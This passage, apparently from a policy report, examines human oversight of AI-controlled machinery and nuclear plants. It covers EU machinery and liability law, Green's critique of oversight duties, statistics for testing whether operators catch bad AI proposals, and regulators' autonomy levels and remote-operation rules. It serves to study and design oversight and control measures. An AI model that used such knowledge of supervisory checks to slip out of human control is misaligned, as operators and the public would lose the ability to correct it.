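The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where it is, and alert them to present or approaching danger that needs their intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is off. Through it, the supervisor can command the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. They may give these commands only if they can see the area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working.

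Under the last condition of the European rule, a controller in a distant office could not restart a truck without a view of the ground around it. The Western Australian mining code also lists blind remote restarts as a hazard.

Under the regulation, the machine's own control system must perform the safety functions, even while carrying out a supervisor's command, so preventing collisions does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must either work in an enclosed, protected area or detect people and obstacles nearby. This is a better division of work than in Uber's test car, which relied on the person in the seat to handle emergencies. The regulation still leaves a familiar gap because it does not limit the number of machines per supervisor.

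Control systems that learn must also keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year.

The Machinery Regulation's starting date did not change in 2026, as the testing company Intertek notes in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, but amendments that year changed how the regulation relates to the AI Act. Before the amendments, AI that served as a safety component in a machine could fall under both laws. Now most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, will not apply directly to such AI. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. In principle, manufacturers will then avoid a second, separate assessment, according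 to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

Intertek describes this as a change of route, not of destination. The trade union federation industriAll Europe disagrees, and calls the move one of the most alarming parts of the agreement because it takes machines out of the Act's strictest regime. Intertek's description fits the design rules reasonably well, since the European Union instructed the Commission to reflect the whole group of requirements that includes Article 14. But that instruction does not cover Article 26, so the employer's duty to appoint competent supervisors with authority has no guaranteed equivalent for machines. General workplace-safety law still requires employers to protect and train their staff, but it was not written to cover the supervision of AI.

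### Who pays when the product is defective

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation after an injury. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive.

Under the new directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on a machine or in the cloud, and an AI developer can be liable as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court judging whether software was defective has to consider the effect of any ability the software has to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

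Complex software could make a defect almost impossible to prove, so the directive helps the claimant. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a driverless loader kept working with its supervisory function off and hit someone, the victim could cite a breach of the Machinery Regulation to invoke this presumption.

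The directive also prevents a manufacturer's liability to the victim from being reduced because a third party's act or omission, such as a supervisor missing a failure, contributed to the damage. If a defective agent overheats a boiler, the operator fails to notice, and the accident injures a visitor, the visitor can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of it from the operator's employer under national law. In the Florida case, by contrast, Tesla was liable for only a third of the compensation because the jury divided the fault.

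The manufacturer can reduce what it pays if the injured person was at fault, so an operator hurt in the same accident might receive less compensation than the visitor. The company that owns the boiler gets nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Whether the company can recover its losses depends on its contract with the supplier and on its insurance. For most of the failures described so far, such as wasted steam or surplus stock, the contract will matter more than the directive.

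### Does requiring oversight make weak systems acceptable?

Ben Green objects to oversight duties as such in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used in government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. He argues that people cannot do what these policies ask, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies do harm by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, and blame that person when it fails, as in the moral crumple zone.

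Article 14 partly answers Green's objection. It adds oversight to the requirements for accuracy, robustness and risk management, and that oversight must particularly address the risks that remain. A provider therefore cannot lawfully sell an unreliable system on the ground that somebody will be watching it. The objection has more force against the Commission's draft examples, which exempt some advisory systems from duties partly because a person makes the decision, even though that human check is untested.

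One reply to Green is that companies can test oversight like any other safeguard. Testing it is easier in a plant than in a court, because an engineer who puts a false reading into a simulator knows what the operator should have done, while nobody can know whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime if released.

The size of the test matters. If a crew catches a share *r* of bad proposals, and each test is independent, the chance that it catches all of *n* is

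P(catches every one) = rⁿ

In the life-support experiment, 57 per cent of people with software caught its mistake. A crew with that catch rate would still have about a 6 per cent chance (0.57⁵) of passing a test that required it to catch five bad proposals. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a crew catches at least 90 per cent of bad proposals, an auditor would need to see it catch 29 in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent. If the crew missed one, the auditor would need 46 in total. The bad proposals should also be varied and unannounced, since operators who know they are being tested will look harder than usual.

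Auditors can examine real decisions too, if the records are good enough. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, distinguishes a record that oversight occurred from evidence of what it involved. In its example, a clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation, and the question is whether the hospital could show six months later what the clinician saw and which version of the model was running. Article 26 requires deployers to keep their logs for at least six months, so an investigator who arrives at a plant after that may find no logs.

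Testing answers Green's first argument better than his second. It can reveal that operators miss two faults in five, but a company can still install the agent and blame the operator. Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review and approval. Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require that evidence. Nuclear regulation comes closer, since the company running a plant has to satisfy a regulator before making changes that affect safety.

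### Levels of autonomy in a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 sets out five "notional" levels to help the agency's staff prepare for applications.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI may affect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | Nothing |
| 1: Insight | People, with a machine's assistance | Optimisation, guidance or business processes that do not affect plant safety, security or control |
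| 2: Collaboration | A person vets and carries out the AI's recommendations | Plant safety, security or control |
| 3: Operation | The AI, under human supervision | Plant safety, security or control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The AI, without human intervention | Plant safety, security or control |

At level 2 a human is in the loop, at level 3 on the loop, and at level 4 out of the loop. The commission expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny. But the scale combines how autonomous the AI is with what it can affect, which is the main difference between levels 1 and 2. An agent that ran the heating in the plant's offices without supervision would be highly autonomous but almost harmless, so it has no obvious place on the scale.

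*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), separates the two questions.

| | A person decides with the AI's help | The AI decides, with supervision or none |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3 | Region 4 |

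The office heating belongs in region 2. An AI that helps design a safety system belongs in region 3, where engineers have time to check its work but an error they miss could be serious. In region 4, people may be unable to check the output within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage when it doesn't. The regulators add that the consequences of failure may sometimes be so severe that a company would find it very hard to justify using AI.

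Their example of an indirect danger is an AI that studies maintenance records for the turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine is not a safety system. With less maintenance, though, it may shut down unexpectedly more often, and each time the reactor may have to shut down too. The effect on safety follows from

rate of unprotected events = shutdowns needed per year × chance that protection fails each time

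If protection fails once in 100,000 demands (an invented figure), one demand a year leads to an unprotected event every 100,000 years on average, and three demands a year lead to one about every 33,000 years. An AI whose advice raises demands from one to three a year triples the risk without acting on the reactor directly, and the operator who approved that advice may have seen only a shorter list of jobs.

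The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and one country's approval of an AI would not bind the others. The regulators write that when a machine makes decisions, the human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour, which could affect how they license reactor operators.

### Staffing and remote operation

Section 50.54 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations sets the minimum crew for existing reactors. A site with one reactor running needs two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. A senior operator must always be in the control room, and a licensed operator must be at the controls. Nobody may use other equipment that affects the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. Software at an electricity grid's control centre therefore may not change a reactor's power without that operator's consent.

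In October 2024 the commission proposed Part 53, a new and more flexible licensing route for commercial reactors. Applicants would propose their own staffing and support it with analysis and tests. If a design needs no human action to keep the public safe in an accident, its operators could be trained by the company and work under a general licence, instead of each obtaining an individual licence from the commission. They would still have to monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they were working, which would allow a remote control room.

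The proposal would also let a reactor follow grid signals automatically, provided that an operator, a control system or a protection system could refuse a demand that threatened safe operation. In effect, an automatic system could make a decision that is now reserved for a licensed person. An applicant would have to check all these details against the rule in force.

### What a licensee would have to show

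The three regulators describe a company that wants to use an AI in the control room to help reactor operators make decisions. No standard covers this exactly, so the regulators would expect the company to find the nearest standards, such as those for control rooms and safety software, identify where the AI does not fit them, and deal with the risk that remains.

Suppose the AI recommends how far to reduce power when a pump that supplies water to the plant's steam generators starts to fail. If nobody acts, the protection system will shut down the reactor in ten minutes. The company might need to show that:

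1. A wrong recommendation cannot disable the protection system, and would not lead to many more shutdowns.
2. Operators can check the recommendation in time. If crews in a simulator take six minutes, they have four to spare.
3. Operators reject bad recommendations, in a test with enough of them to mean something.
4. The model stays fixed between approved updates, and the company repeats the tests after each one.
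5. A full crew can still run the plant when the AI is off.

The second item could change the whole case, because if crews need twelve minutes to check the recommendation, they cannot verify it before the shutdown, and anyone who approves it in time is guessing. The AI would then behave like a system in region 4, although the company would call it advisory.

Letting the AI reduce power by itself would openly move it to region 4. The company could no longer rely on the operator to catch an error before the AI acted, and would need a simpler, independent system to limit what the AI could do. In *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration*, a presentation for the US commission, Dennis (2023) says a reviewer should also consider how control passes back to people, how quickly they must act, and whether the plant should go to a safe, stable state instead.

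If the crew worked in another city, the company would also have to show what happens when the connection fails. An operator who cannot see the reactor cannot supervise the AI or send a shutdown command, so the plant would have to detect the lost connection and reach a safe state without the operator or the AI.
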